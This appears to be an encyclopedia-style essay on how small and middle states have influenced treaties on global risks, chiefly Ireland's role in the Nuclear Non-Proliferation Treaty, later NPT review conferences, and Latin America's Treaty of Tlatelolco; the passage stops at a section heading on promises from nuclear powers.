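# The role of small and middle states in catastrophic-risk diplomacy

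## What small and middle states are, and how they can influence treaties

Small and middle states are countries with less military and economic strength than the great powers. They make up most of the world's countries. Since the late 1950s, some of them have started, shaped or blocked agreements on global dangers, including nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Scholars disagree about how much this influence matters, since a great power can usually stay out of an agreement it dislikes.

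States are very unequal in size. The United States, China, Japan and Germany together produce more than half of the world's output (Snidal, Hale and colleagues, *The power of the “weak” and international organizations*, 2024), and over three quarters of states have an economy less than a hundredth the size of the American one. More than half of United Nations (UN) members have fewer than 10 million people.

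A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale, such as nuclear war, a severe pandemic or loss of control over AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many catastrophes would not be existential. A pandemic, for example, could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave the survivors able to rebuild. For some low-lying island states, "existential" has a second meaning, because rising seas threaten the existence of the state itself.

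The countries that create a catastrophic risk are rarely the only ones to suffer from it. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory it controlled. *Leading by Norms?* (Giovannini 2024) puts their combined yield at more than 7,200 Hiroshima bombs. The Soviet Union carried out 456 tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan without telling local people how dangerous they were. A nuclear war would spread the damage much further. In the early 1980s American scientists, including Carl Sagan and Richard Turco, ran climate simulations in which a large war darkened and cooled the planet, possibly enough to ruin harvests and cause famine in countries that had taken no part. Greenhouse gases mix through the whole atmosphere wherever they are emitted, and travellers can carry a new virus to any country with an airport. So a government with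 no nuclear weapons, low emissions and no AI laboratory still has a stake in what other countries do with theirs, and few ways to protect itself except through international agreements.

### Who counts as small or middle

Small states are usually defined by population. According to *Small State Foreign Policy* (Thorhallsson and Steinsson, 2017), most scholars draw the line at 10 or 15 million people and some at 30 million. Others think population alone is too crude a measure. They also consider the economy, the quality of the administration, the ambitions of the country's leaders and how outsiders see it, or they treat size as relative, so that even a populous country is small if its neighbours are much larger. For treaty-making, the most useful definition is that a small state has few people and resources, and cannot change an international outcome alone by force or money.

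"Middle power" is a vaguer term. *The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026) traces it to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat who described states strong enough to stand without help from others, and finds that there is still no agreed definition or list of members. If the term is defined by size, it means the states just below the top. With the United States and China at the top, that could include most other members of the G20, the group of large economies.

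A behavioural definition identifies middle powers by how they conduct diplomacy. The standard account comes from the political scientists Cooper, Higgott and Nossal, who studied Australia and Canada in the early 1990s. As Efstathopoulos (2018) summarises it in *Middle Powers and the Behavioural Model*, a middle power presents itself as a good international citizen, prefers multilateral agreements and helps to manage crises. It concentrates its diplomats on a few issues, offers ideas and organising work where it lacks money, and builds coalitions of like-minded states.

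Finally, a middle power may be a state whose government says it is one. Australian and Canadian diplomats promoted the label after the Second World War to gain a role for their countries at the UN.

None of these tests works well alone. A state can meet the size test but do nothing with its size. The behavioural test can be criticised as circular, because it defines middle powers as the states that practise middle-power diplomacy and defines that diplomacy as what middle powers practise. Efstathopoulos would fix this by judging states on their results as well as their diplomatic style. Self-description is probably the weakest test, because governments use the label to dignify whatever policy they have.

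Some states are hard to classify. The United Kingdom is middle-sized next to the United States or China and does a good deal of coalition diplomacy, but it has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and Patrick expects its government to resist being called a middle power. India has the world's largest population and sees itself as a future great power. Yet it works with the United States on security in the Indian Ocean, buys Russian oil and negotiates with China over their border, a pattern that Higgott (2026) treats as typical of today's middle powers. Singapore, with about six million people, is small by every population threshold, and its diplomats founded the UN's Forum of Small States in 1992. But its economy is larger than that of South Africa, a G20 member with about ten times the population. Thorhallsson and Steinsson allow for such cases, noting that wealth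 in resources or a strategic position can inflate a small state's influence.

Loosely defined, a middle power is a state below the great powers with enough wealth, diplomats or expertise to lead on chosen issues. Which states count can depend on the issue. Britain and India are among the nine nuclear-armed states, so in talks on nuclear disarmament other middle powers put pressure on them. In debates about AI, "middle power" often means any advanced economy other than the United States and China.

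Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, brought the term "middle power" back into everyday politics with a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, on 20 January 2026. Carney (2026), in *Davos 2026*, described a "rupture" in the world order, with great powers using tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce others. He argued that middle powers bargain from weakness when they each negotiate alone with a dominant state, and end up competing to be the most accommodating. He proposed "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different issues, because, in a widely quoted phrase, "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He did not list the middle powers, and came closest to defining them when he said that they lack the markets, armies and leverage that let great powers dictate terms.

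The speech drew much praise, though not from US President Donald Trump, as Berry and Shelton (2026) reported in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'*. Patrick is sympathetic to the idea of a middle-power coalition but warns that these states differ in interests, values and institutions. He expects shifting subsets of them to cooperate on particular projects, as does Carney in calling for variable geometry.

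### What the rules of a meeting decide

A weak state's influence depends heavily on how the meeting makes decisions. In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting for important questions, such as peace and security, and a simple majority for the rest. Members that abstain do not count as voting. No state can veto the Assembly's resolutions. Most are only recommendations, but the Assembly can use them to start treaty negotiations.

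The Security Council can issue orders that bind every UN member. Nine of its fifteen members must vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive decision.

Many other bodies work by consensus, which means any participating state can block a decision by objecting. Snidal and colleagues observe that this gives the Caribbean island of St Lucia as much formal power as the United States at the World Trade Organization (WTO). But a great power can withstand the resentment caused by blocking a decision more easily than St Lucia can.

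Suppose that 128 states are negotiating, and 120 support a proposal while eight oppose it. Under consensus the proposal fails, because one objection is enough to block it. Under a two-thirds rule it passes, because it needs only 86 votes, and blocking it would take 43. If abstentions do not count, the proposal can pass with even fewer votes. Sixteen in favour would be enough against the eight opponents, even if the other 104 states abstained. A great power that only frightens supporters into abstaining may therefore still lose the vote. In the Security Council, by contrast, a proposal with fourteen of the fifteen votes would still fail if a permanent member voted no.

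Consensus can help weak states as well as strong ones, because it gives a small state a veto over a deal it fears. Voting may also help weak states less than it seems to, because a two-thirds vote settles only the wording of a treaty. A treaty binds only the states that choose to join, so the eight opponents can ignore it.

States join a treaty in stages. By signing, a government signals support for the text and becomes obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Ratification, often after a vote in parliament, is the state's formal consent to be bound. The treaty binds the states that have ratified it once it enters into force, and the drafters choose the condition for that. They can require a certain number of ratifications, or they can name states that must be among those ratifying. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 such states,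 several of which have never ratified, so it is still not in force. Requiring only a small number of ratifications, from any states, lets willing states go ahead, but perhaps without the countries whose conduct matters most.

The chair of a conference can affect a treaty as much as the voting rule does. Chairs decide who speaks and when, choose the small groups that settle the hardest passages, and can offer a compromise draft when delegations are stuck. They also announce whether consensus exists. At the 2010 UN climate conference in Cancún, Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, declared the agreement adopted over Bolivia's objection, ruling that consensus did not give one country a veto. Small and middle states chair conferences fairly often. Tommy Koh of Singapore presided over the final stage of the conference that produced the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Thorhallsson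 and Steinsson offer the plausible explanation that small states seem neutral and unthreatening, so rivals trust them with mediation they would not entrust to a large state.

States blocked by a veto can also try forum shifting, which means moving an issue to a body with different members or voting rules. Snidal and colleagues describe how Mexico challenged American tariffs on corn brooms under the North American trade agreement instead of at the WTO, because it wanted to avoid an unfavourable precedent there. Great powers also shift forums, and they have more forums to choose from.

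### Why a weak state might get its way

In *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969), the American political scientist Robert Keohane sorted states by how far their leaders could hope to affect the international system. Many could not hope to do so alone but could through alliances and international organisations, which gave them a strong reason to value such bodies. Organisations also supply information that a small foreign ministry could not gather itself, and give it one place to meet every other member government. In a later passage quoted by Snidal and colleagues, Keohane wrote that the privileged created many institutions, too often for their own benefit, but that without institutions the strong would dictate more directly.

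Keohane's argument explains why weak states take part in negotiations, but it explains less well why a strong state would concede anything to them. Habeeb argued in *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation* that overall strength is a poor guide to such concessions. They depend instead on how good each side's alternatives to a deal are, how committed each side is, and how far each can get the result it wants by acting alone. Scholars call the resulting leverage issue-specific power. A state has it when it holds something that others need in that particular negotiation. *The Panama Canal Negotiations*, by Habeeb and Zartman, follows one such contest from the riots of January 1964 in the American-run Canal Zone to the new treaty that Panama won in 1977.

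Iceland's "Cod Wars" with Britain fit the scheme. Iceland depended on fishing far more than Britain did, so it was the more committed side. Its coastguard could cut the nets of British trawlers, which gave it some control over the outcome. Most importantly, Iceland was a wavering member of the NATO military alliance, which needed its location, so Britain and its allies had reason to avoid a long dispute. Iceland got its wider fishing limits. The lesson does not apply to every small state, since few have anything as useful as Iceland's location.

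A middle power without such an asset can still be useful. Cooper and colleagues describe middle powers as catalysts, which supply the idea and the political energy to start an initiative, and as facilitators, which plan meetings, set agendas and gather supporters. Great powers often have little wish to do this unglamorous work. Higgott, one of those colleagues, now writes that middle powers were never such good international citizens as the model suggested, and that today's are more pragmatic and play the great powers off against each other. This weakens the model's account of their motives but not of their methods, because a self-interested government can draft texts and recruit supporters as well as a high-minded one.

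*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes what such recruiting can achieve. It defines a norm as a shared standard of proper conduct. Norm entrepreneurs, who can be people, organisations or states, promote a new standard and persuade a first group of governments to adopt it. After a tipping point, other states follow because they feel pressure to conform or want legitimacy and esteem, and eventually people stop arguing about the norm. The paper's main example is women's suffrage. It took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, for twenty states to adopt it, but only another twenty years for about 48 more to do so.

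Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted a norm, and that some states matter more than others. A "critical" state is one whose absence would compromise the goal, such as a producer of the weapon that a treaty bans. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Britain and France, both producers, began supporting the ban in mid-1997, and by December the number of supporters had doubled. Their article says that 124 states had ratified the treaty by then, but those states had only signed it, and it entered into force in 1999. The one-third figure is a tentative generalisation from past cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has explained why tipping occurs or how to predict it.

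Realists, who hold that the distribution of power decides international outcomes regardless of the rules, think such influence is marginal because great powers tolerate only what does little harm to their interests. Strong states do often put pressure on weak ones. Large states have threatened to close their markets to deter weaker ones from bringing complaints at the WTO, and some governments skip controversial votes in the UN General Assembly because they fear punishment for voting the wrong way. The imbalance is extreme in nuclear affairs. In *The Diplomacy of Resistance*, Ritchie and Egeland (2018) write that the five states recognised as nuclear-weapon states by the Non-Proliferation Treaty account for about 60 per cent of the world's military spending. They add that the ability to organise resistance to change is itself a large part of being strong.

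A list of successful treaties cannot show how much influence small states have, because concessions that mattered to a great power look much the same on paper as those that didn't. Both realists and their critics can cite the landmine ban. The United States refused to join and kept the option of using mines in Korea, as a realist would predict. But American officials felt obliged to explain themselves, which Finnemore and Sikkink take as evidence that the norm influenced them too. Snidal and colleagues take a position between these views, arguing that powerful states accept rules partly because open coercion has serious drawbacks. If so, a coalition without force or money can still make refusal less attractive. It is much less certain that the coalition can do this enough to change a great power's decision about a weapon it believes it needs.

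## Ireland, the neutral states and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the main agreement limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, and 191 countries have joined it. It grew out of a 1958 proposal by Ireland, which had joined the UN only in 1955, belonged to no military alliance and had an army of at most 10,000 poorly equipped regulars. States without nuclear weapons have bargained over the treaty with the nuclear powers ever since.

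### Aiken's resolutions, 1958 to 1961

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and France was preparing its first test. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, thought that full disarmament was many years away and wanted at least to stop the problem from growing. He argued in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that the danger would rise faster than the number of countries with the bomb (*Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken*, 1958). The first owners, he said, had great cities to lose and faced rivals that could retaliate. He expected that as bombs became cheaper, poorer states with bitter local quarrels would get them, and eventually revolutionary groups would too. Because great powers usually take sides in local wars, he warned, one obsolete bomb could set off a worldwide nuclear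 war.

Aiken submitted a draft resolution to set up a study commission, and an amendment to an American-backed resolution on nuclear tests. Under the amendment, the nuclear powers would not supply nuclear weapons to other states while test-ban talks lasted, and the other states would not make any. This exchange of promises later became the core of the NPT.

He answered four objections in advance. He responded to the complaint that he was dividing countries into nuclear haves and have-nots by saying that a voluntary promise takes nothing from a state's sovereignty. He said his proposal would still be needed under a test ban, because a country could build or receive bombs without testing them. He granted that inspectors had no sure way to detect a bomb secretly given to another country, but doubted that a nuclear power would risk exposure to give away part of its own strength. Finally, he called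 the worry about military alliances hypothetical, since no nuclear power had yet put its weapons under an ally's control.

That worry was a practical one for the United States, because in December 1957 NATO had decided to store American nuclear weapons on allies' territory to reassure them after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. The State Department called the Irish idea "potentially dangerous" and gave six reasons to oppose it, according to the National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. The historian Mervyn O'Driscoll, in a chapter of Lottaz and Iwama's *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime*, writes that several American allies privately agreed with Aiken but would not vote against Washington. Aiken withdrew the resolution and asked for a vote on only one paragraph, which stated that more nuclear-armed states would increase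 tension and make disarmament harder. It passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions. The Soviet bloc voted in favour, apparently because the sudden request gave it no time to agree on a position and Poland, which was friendly to Ireland, voted first.

In 1959 Aiken made the proposal much easier for the West to accept. He assured the Americans that they could keep nuclear weapons on an ally's soil if the ally made none of its own, and he counted France as a nuclear power before it had tested a bomb. He asked only that a new ten-nation disarmament committee consider the question. Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, concluded that he could hardly oppose a mere referral. The Assembly adopted the resolution with 68 votes in favour, but the Soviet bloc had abstained in committee because it was concerned about NATO's nuclear arrangements.

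The 1960 text went further, asking nuclear and non-nuclear states for immediate pledges that would be temporary and voluntary. Ghana, Japan, Mexico and Morocco co-sponsored it. The United States first told the Irish that it would not object, then changed its mind in November and abstained, along with many of its allies. This time the Soviet bloc voted in favour, so Aiken had now won each superpower's support once, but in different years.

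Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, secured a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, after John F. Kennedy's administration took a firmer line on the issue. The new text called for a permanent international agreement. *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Ronan, 1961), a confidential report by an Irish delegate, describes how the delegation adjusted it. To suit the Soviet Union, the delegation moved the mention of inspection from the operative part to the preamble. It declined to co-sponsor a Swedish draft about states refusing to host an ally's nuclear weapons, since that would have set NATO against Ireland too. France would have abstained in any vote, so the Irish persuaded the French delegation to let the resolution pass by acclamation. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 4 December.

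The most important compromise was over the word "control". Under the resolution, nuclear powers would promise not to relinquish control of their weapons, and other states would promise not to acquire it. A country with American bombs on its territory had not acquired control as long as Americans kept custody of them. The resolution therefore covered the new nuclear powers that Aiken feared without affecting NATO's arrangements. Several NATO governments still disliked it, and O'Driscoll gives Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, much of the credit for overcoming their resistance.

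Aiken also had critics at home. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* recounts that opposition politicians said "a tiny country" had no business in such matters, and that the deputy prime minister, Seán MacEntee, raised objections about sovereignty and inequality. The inequality was real, but by 1961 Ireland had produced a text on the spread of nuclear weapons that both superpowers accepted, which no other government had done.

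### Eight states in Geneva

In March 1962 the negotiations moved to a new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union. It had five members from each Cold War alliance and eight from neither: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. The Americans were keen for Ireland to join, but Aiken declined because his ministry was short of staff and had no disarmament section. A handful of Irish diplomats had been able to get a one-page resolution through the Assembly each autumn, but they could not have staffed a negotiation that lasted six years.

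The talks soon stalled over the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germany would take part. The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that allowed it. While the superpowers were deadlocked, the eight non-aligned states at the talks wrote in a joint memorandum that a ban on spreading nuclear weapons should be "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to end the arms race and reduce existing stocks. On 19 November 1965 the UN General Assembly turned their ideas into five principles in its resolution *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons*. The treaty should have no loopholes, balance the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states, be a step towards disarmament, include workable provisions to make it effective, and leave states free to set up regional nuclear-weapon-free zones.

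Aiken mainly wanted to prevent a small country's bomb from dragging the great powers into war, while the eight also wanted to end the great powers' arms race. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a set of lecture notes, argues that the usual account of the treaty as a single bargain hides the conflict between these two aims, which still causes problems for the treaty.

Sweden, India and Mexico led the eight, but they wanted different things. Alva Myrdal, the Swedish negotiator, wanted to combine the treaty with a complete test ban and a halt to producing fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs. Both measures would have bound the nuclear powers as well. Sweden had some issue-specific power because it was technically capable of building a bomb and had postponed deciding whether to do so. India was more worried about China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested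 a bomb in 1964. An Indian envoy toured four capitals in 1967 to ask for protection against Chinese nuclear attack or blackmail. The tour produced only a Security Council resolution, which an Indian commentator described as an umbrella "without a handle", and India never joined the treaty.

Mexico did the most to reconcile the two sides. By August 1967 the superpowers had agreed on most of a draft, in which disarmament appeared only in the preamble. Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, proposed moving it into the body of the treaty, where it would be binding. He admitted that a duty to negotiate was "an imperfect obligation", but wanted more than a statement of intention. The superpowers accepted such a duty in Article VI, but left out his phrase "with all speed and perseverance" and his list of specific measures, which began with a ban on all nuclear tests.

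The General Assembly still had to approve the treaty, which gave the non-aligned states one more chance to change it. In the spring of 1968 the American ambassador counted 80 reliable votes and his Soviet colleague 60. Alfonso García Robles, Mexico's deputy foreign minister, told them that some changes could bring the total above 100. Latin America had 24 votes and Africa 32, so the two powers strengthened the promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. But they refused to mention the "manufacture and perfection" of nuclear weapons in Article VI, because that would have amounted to a freeze on their arsenals. On 12 June the Assembly commended the treaty by more than 90 votes to four, with 21 abstentions.

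### The bargain

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire the weapons, and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material to bombs. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and can expect help with it. Article VI requires every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

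The superpowers settled the central prohibitions between themselves once the United States gave up the Multilateral Force. Washington wanted them because it feared an unstable world of many nuclear powers, and Moscow because it feared a West German bomb. The non-aligned states added Article VI, the promise of help with nuclear energy and a clause protecting regional zones, but failed to get a test ban, a halt to producing fissile material, or compulsory inspections in the nuclear powers. The UN General Assembly's *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966), adopted by 97 votes to two, asked the Geneva committee to consider a promise that nuclear powers would not attack states without nuclear weapons on their territory, but the treaty contains no such promise.

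This mostly fits the realist view, because the superpowers refused everything that would soon have limited their arsenals. But they could not dictate the text, because the treaty would be of little use unless the countries that might build nuclear weapons joined it. Jonathan Hunt, another contributor to Lottaz and Iwama, calls the non-aligned states "architects as well as prisoners of their device". Article VI has also mattered more than seemed likely in 1968, because governments have based diplomatic campaigns, and later court cases, on it.

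### The 1995 extension and the thirteen steps

The treaty's members hold a review conference about every five years. The treaty also required them to decide by majority, 25 years after it entered into force in 1970, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The four nuclear powers other than China campaigned for an indefinite extension. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred a series of 25-year periods, which would have given them regular opportunities to demand progress on disarmament.

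At the 1995 conference in New York, South Africa helped to settle whether the treaty would become permanent. It had built six nuclear bombs under apartheid and then dismantled them, so other non-nuclear states took its opinion seriously. It supported indefinite extension, but wanted it accompanied by stronger reviews and a set of disarmament principles, including a test-ban treaty by 1996. Egypt objected to making the treaty permanent while Israel, a neighbour with nuclear weapons, remained outside it. To satisfy Egypt and other Arab states, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, combined these decisions in a package, which the conference adopted without a vote.

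The test-ban treaty was ready in 1996, as promised, but little else followed. In June 1998 Ireland, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand, Slovenia, South Africa and Sweden formed the New Agenda Coalition to press for faster disarmament. Slovenia, which hoped to join NATO, soon left. The group was deliberately cross-regional, and the Middle Powers Initiative, a network of citizens' organisations, campaigned alongside it for similar steps, as *A fast track to zero nuclear weapons* describes. The coalition's first UN resolution called on the nuclear powers to make "an unequivocal commitment to the speedy and total elimination" of their weapons, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Irish call for abolition of nuclear arms wins decisive UN support*. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, but most of their non-nuclear NATO allies abstained rather than reject the demand.

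At the 2000 review conference, the New Agenda Coalition, which included Ireland, negotiated directly with the five nuclear powers. The agreed document listed thirteen practical steps and included an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals, but it omitted the word "speedy" from the coalition's earlier wording.

| What states promised (step numbers) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bring the test-ban treaty into force (1) | Not done |
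| Stop nuclear tests until then (2) | Mostly done; in 2024 Giovannini counted only North Korea outside the moratorium |
| Negotiate a ban on fissile material for weapons within five years (3) | Negotiations never began |
| Set up a disarmament body in the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva (4) | Only temporary discussion groups, from 2018 |
| Make cuts irreversible, eliminate nuclear arsenals and aim for general disarmament (5, 6, 11) | No deadlines; all five powers keep their arsenals |
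| Complete two US–Russian arms treaties, START II and III, and preserve the treaty limiting missile defences (7) | The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002; neither START treaty took effect |
| Put surplus weapons material under IAEA checks (8, 10) | Little done |
| Cut arsenals, disclose more, lower alert levels and rely less on nuclear weapons (9) | Partly done; several powers made cuts, but China's arsenal is growing |
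| Report regularly and improve verification (12, 13) | Partly done |

The five powers have come close to full compliance only on the testing moratorium, and they had already stopped testing before 2000. The United States and Russia reduced their arsenals under later treaties, but the last of these, New START, expired in February 2026.

### The failed conferences

The 2005 review conference ended without a substantive agreement after the United States refused to reaffirm the promises of 2000. The 2010 conference agreed on a 64-point action plan and on a 2012 meeting about the Middle East zone, but the meeting never took place. The next three conferences failed. In 2015 the United States, with British and Canadian support, blocked the final document over another plan for a Middle East meeting. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in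 Ukraine.

The 2026 conference broke down over Iran. One paragraph of the eight-page draft held by its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, stated that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted on naming Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran refused, and objected that an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites had been removed. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus. He said he did not put the draft to the conference because he wanted to stay neutral. No state therefore had to block it formally.

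Non-nuclear states wanted different things from this conference. Iran and some others sought a condemnation of the attacks, which had hit facilities under IAEA inspection. Many states, including Western ones, wanted the text to express concern about the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Others renewed the call for a Middle East zone. These divisions help explain the weakness of non-nuclear states. In Giovannini's view, such states once gained much of their influence from unity against shared grievances such as colonialism and the arms race.

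All three conferences ended in deadlock over a single regional issue, and Mark Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that future ones should not focus on such issues. That might make agreement easier, but Egypt could fairly reply that the Middle East resolution was part of the deal that secured the 1995 extension. Other obstacles would remain. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Arms Control Today's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) warns that the review process is becoming irrelevant. Many non-nuclear states had already gone outside it in 2017 to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons.

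### Did the 1995 extension give away their leverage?

Critics of the 1995 decision to make the treaty permanent argue that non-nuclear states gave up their main bargaining tool. Until then, the nuclear powers knew they would need a majority to keep the treaty in force.

The test ban is the best evidence for this view. Formal negotiations began in 1994, with the extension vote approaching, and met the deadline set by the 1995 package. States agreed to the thirteen steps when no such vote was pending, and the nuclear powers ignored many of them. But the end of the Cold War had also made a test ban much easier to achieve. Governments also finished the text more than a year after the extension, when the supposed leverage was gone.

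The treaty also did little for disarmament before its indefinite extension in 1995. The world's nuclear stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. Two of the four review conferences before 1995 ended without an agreed declaration, compared with four of the six held after it. The later record is worse, but there have been too few conferences to draw a firm conclusion.

Non-nuclear states also probably could not have used the threat. Canada had collected signatures supporting indefinite extension from more than 100 of the treaty's 178 members, so the opponents could not have won a vote. South Africa and Egypt could still offer consensus, which the nuclear powers wanted because a permanent treaty imposed on a large, resentful minority would have been weaker. Letting the treaty lapse would also have hurt the non-nuclear states. As a French observer remarked in 1968, most of them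 could not build a bomb and liked the idea that their neighbours would not build one either.

So the extension probably took away their power to obtain new promises at regular intervals, which would have started with a vote in 2020 if Indonesia's side had won. It is much less likely to have prevented actual disarmament. They can still refuse consensus at a review conference, but the treaty continues whether or not the conference agrees. They can also leave the treaty on three months' notice, though doing so would weaken the rule that keeps their neighbours from building nuclear weapons.

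## Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone

A nuclear-weapon-free zone is a group of countries that ban nuclear weapons from their territory by treaty, including weapons that belong to an ally. Latin American states created the first one in an inhabited region with the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in Mexico City in February 1967, more than a year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean now belong to it, and four other regions have followed its model. But Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, took 27 years to accept the treaty in full, so it is hard to tell how much it restrained them.

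### From the missile crisis to a treaty

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the superpowers came close to war over a deployment in which the rest of Latin America had no say. Brazil suggested a regional ban on nuclear weapons at the UN that autumn, and Mexico's president, Adolfo López Mateos, then took up the idea. The Nobel Prize's *Alfonso García Robles* describes the idea as partly an outcome of the crisis. On 29 April 1963 López Mateos and the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Ecuador announced that they were willing to sign an agreement not to "manufacture, store, or test nuclear weapons or devices for launching nuclear weapons".

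Eleven Latin American states sponsored a resolution supporting the plan, and the UN General Assembly adopted it that November. Mexico spent the next year consulting other governments. Meanwhile, a military coup in Brazil, one of the original five, brought in rulers who were more interested in keeping their nuclear options open.

Alfonso García Robles, a lawyer and former Mexican ambassador to Brazil, chaired the talks throughout and later shared the 1982 Nobel Peace Prize with Sweden's Alva Myrdal. In his Nobel lecture, *The Latin American Nuclear-Weapon Free Zone*, García Robles (1982) attributes much of the success to careful preparation. A conference in Mexico City in November 1964 set up a commission to draft the treaty, and it held four sessions over two years. The commission finished the articles on inspections first, although disarmament talks usually leave them until late. Where governments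 could not agree, it included both versions in the draft and sent them to the governments to study. By the last session only a few questions remained.

At that session the delegates also replaced "denuclearization" in the treaty's title with "prohibition of nuclear weapons", to make clear that they did not oppose nuclear power, according to a later IAEA speech. They approved the text unanimously on 12 February 1967, and 14 of the commission's 21 members signed it two days later. Cuba had stayed away, demanding among other things that the United States leave its base at Guantánamo Bay. In December the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 82 votes to none, with 28 abstentions, according to the Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*.

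### What the treaty bans and how members check

Article 1 of the original *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1967, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) requires members to prevent anyone from testing, using, making, acquiring, storing or deploying nuclear weapons on their territory. This is stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a country host an ally's bombs. Under Tlatelolco, Cuba could not have accepted the Soviet missiles with their warheads, even under Soviet guard.

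The ban has gaps. The presidents had promised to give up launching devices, but the treaty does not count a missile as a nuclear weapon if it can be separated from the warhead. Each member can decide whether to let foreign ships or aircraft carrying nuclear weapons pass through. Article 18 also allows nuclear explosions "for peaceful purposes", which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. A member planning one must give notice and let observers inspect the device and the site. The US government said it read the treaty as banning these explosions too, because a peaceful device uses the same technology as a bomb. Brazil and Argentina read it as permitting them. The article remains in the treaty, and a paper for the BISA (2026) conference of international-relations scholars lists it among the treaty's weaknesses.

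Members check one another through the IAEA and a regional agency, OPANAL, based in Mexico City. Each member must negotiate an inspection agreement with the IAEA and report twice a year that nothing forbidden has happened on its territory. Under the original text, any member that suspected another of cheating could ask OPANAL's five-member council for a special inspection. The council had to arrange it immediately, and the accused country had to give inspectors full access. The accuser normally paid for the inspection, which presumably discouraged frivolous requests. OPANAL cannot punish violations, but its members can report them to the UN Security Council.

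### Letting willing states go first

The hardest dispute was about when the treaty should take effect. A group led by Mexico wanted it to bind each state as soon as that state ratified. Brazil and Argentina wanted it to take effect only after four conditions were met. Every state in the region had to ratify it, all outside powers with territories there had to ratify one protocol, all nuclear powers had to ratify another, and every member had to have an inspection agreement with the IAEA. A single state could then have kept the treaty from ever taking effect by not ratifying. A similar rule has kept the 1996 test-ban treaty from taking effect.

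The compromise in Article 28 (now Article 29) kept the four conditions but let each state waive them for itself. Mexico ratified in September 1967 and waived them all. El Salvador did the same on 22 April 1968, and the treaty took effect between the two. Once the treaty was in force for eleven states, they could set up OPANAL, which they did in 1969. Brazil ratified without a waiver in January 1968, as did Chile in 1974, so the treaty did not bind either of them. Argentina signed but did not ratify.

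If Brazil had never waived the conditions, it would have had to wait for France, which ratified its protocol in 1992, and for Cuba, the last country in the region to join, on 23 October 2002. García Robles concluded that no state can force another to join a zone or stop willing states from forming one. By January 1989 the treaty was in force for 23 states.

The weakness of this arrangement is that a treaty can attract mainly countries that were never going to build a bomb. Argentina and Brazil, the two countries in the region most able to build one, were not bound by Tlatelolco for a quarter of a century. But the willing states had a working agency and could start asking the nuclear powers for promises, which they could not have done if everyone had waited for Cuba.

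### Promises from the nuclear powers

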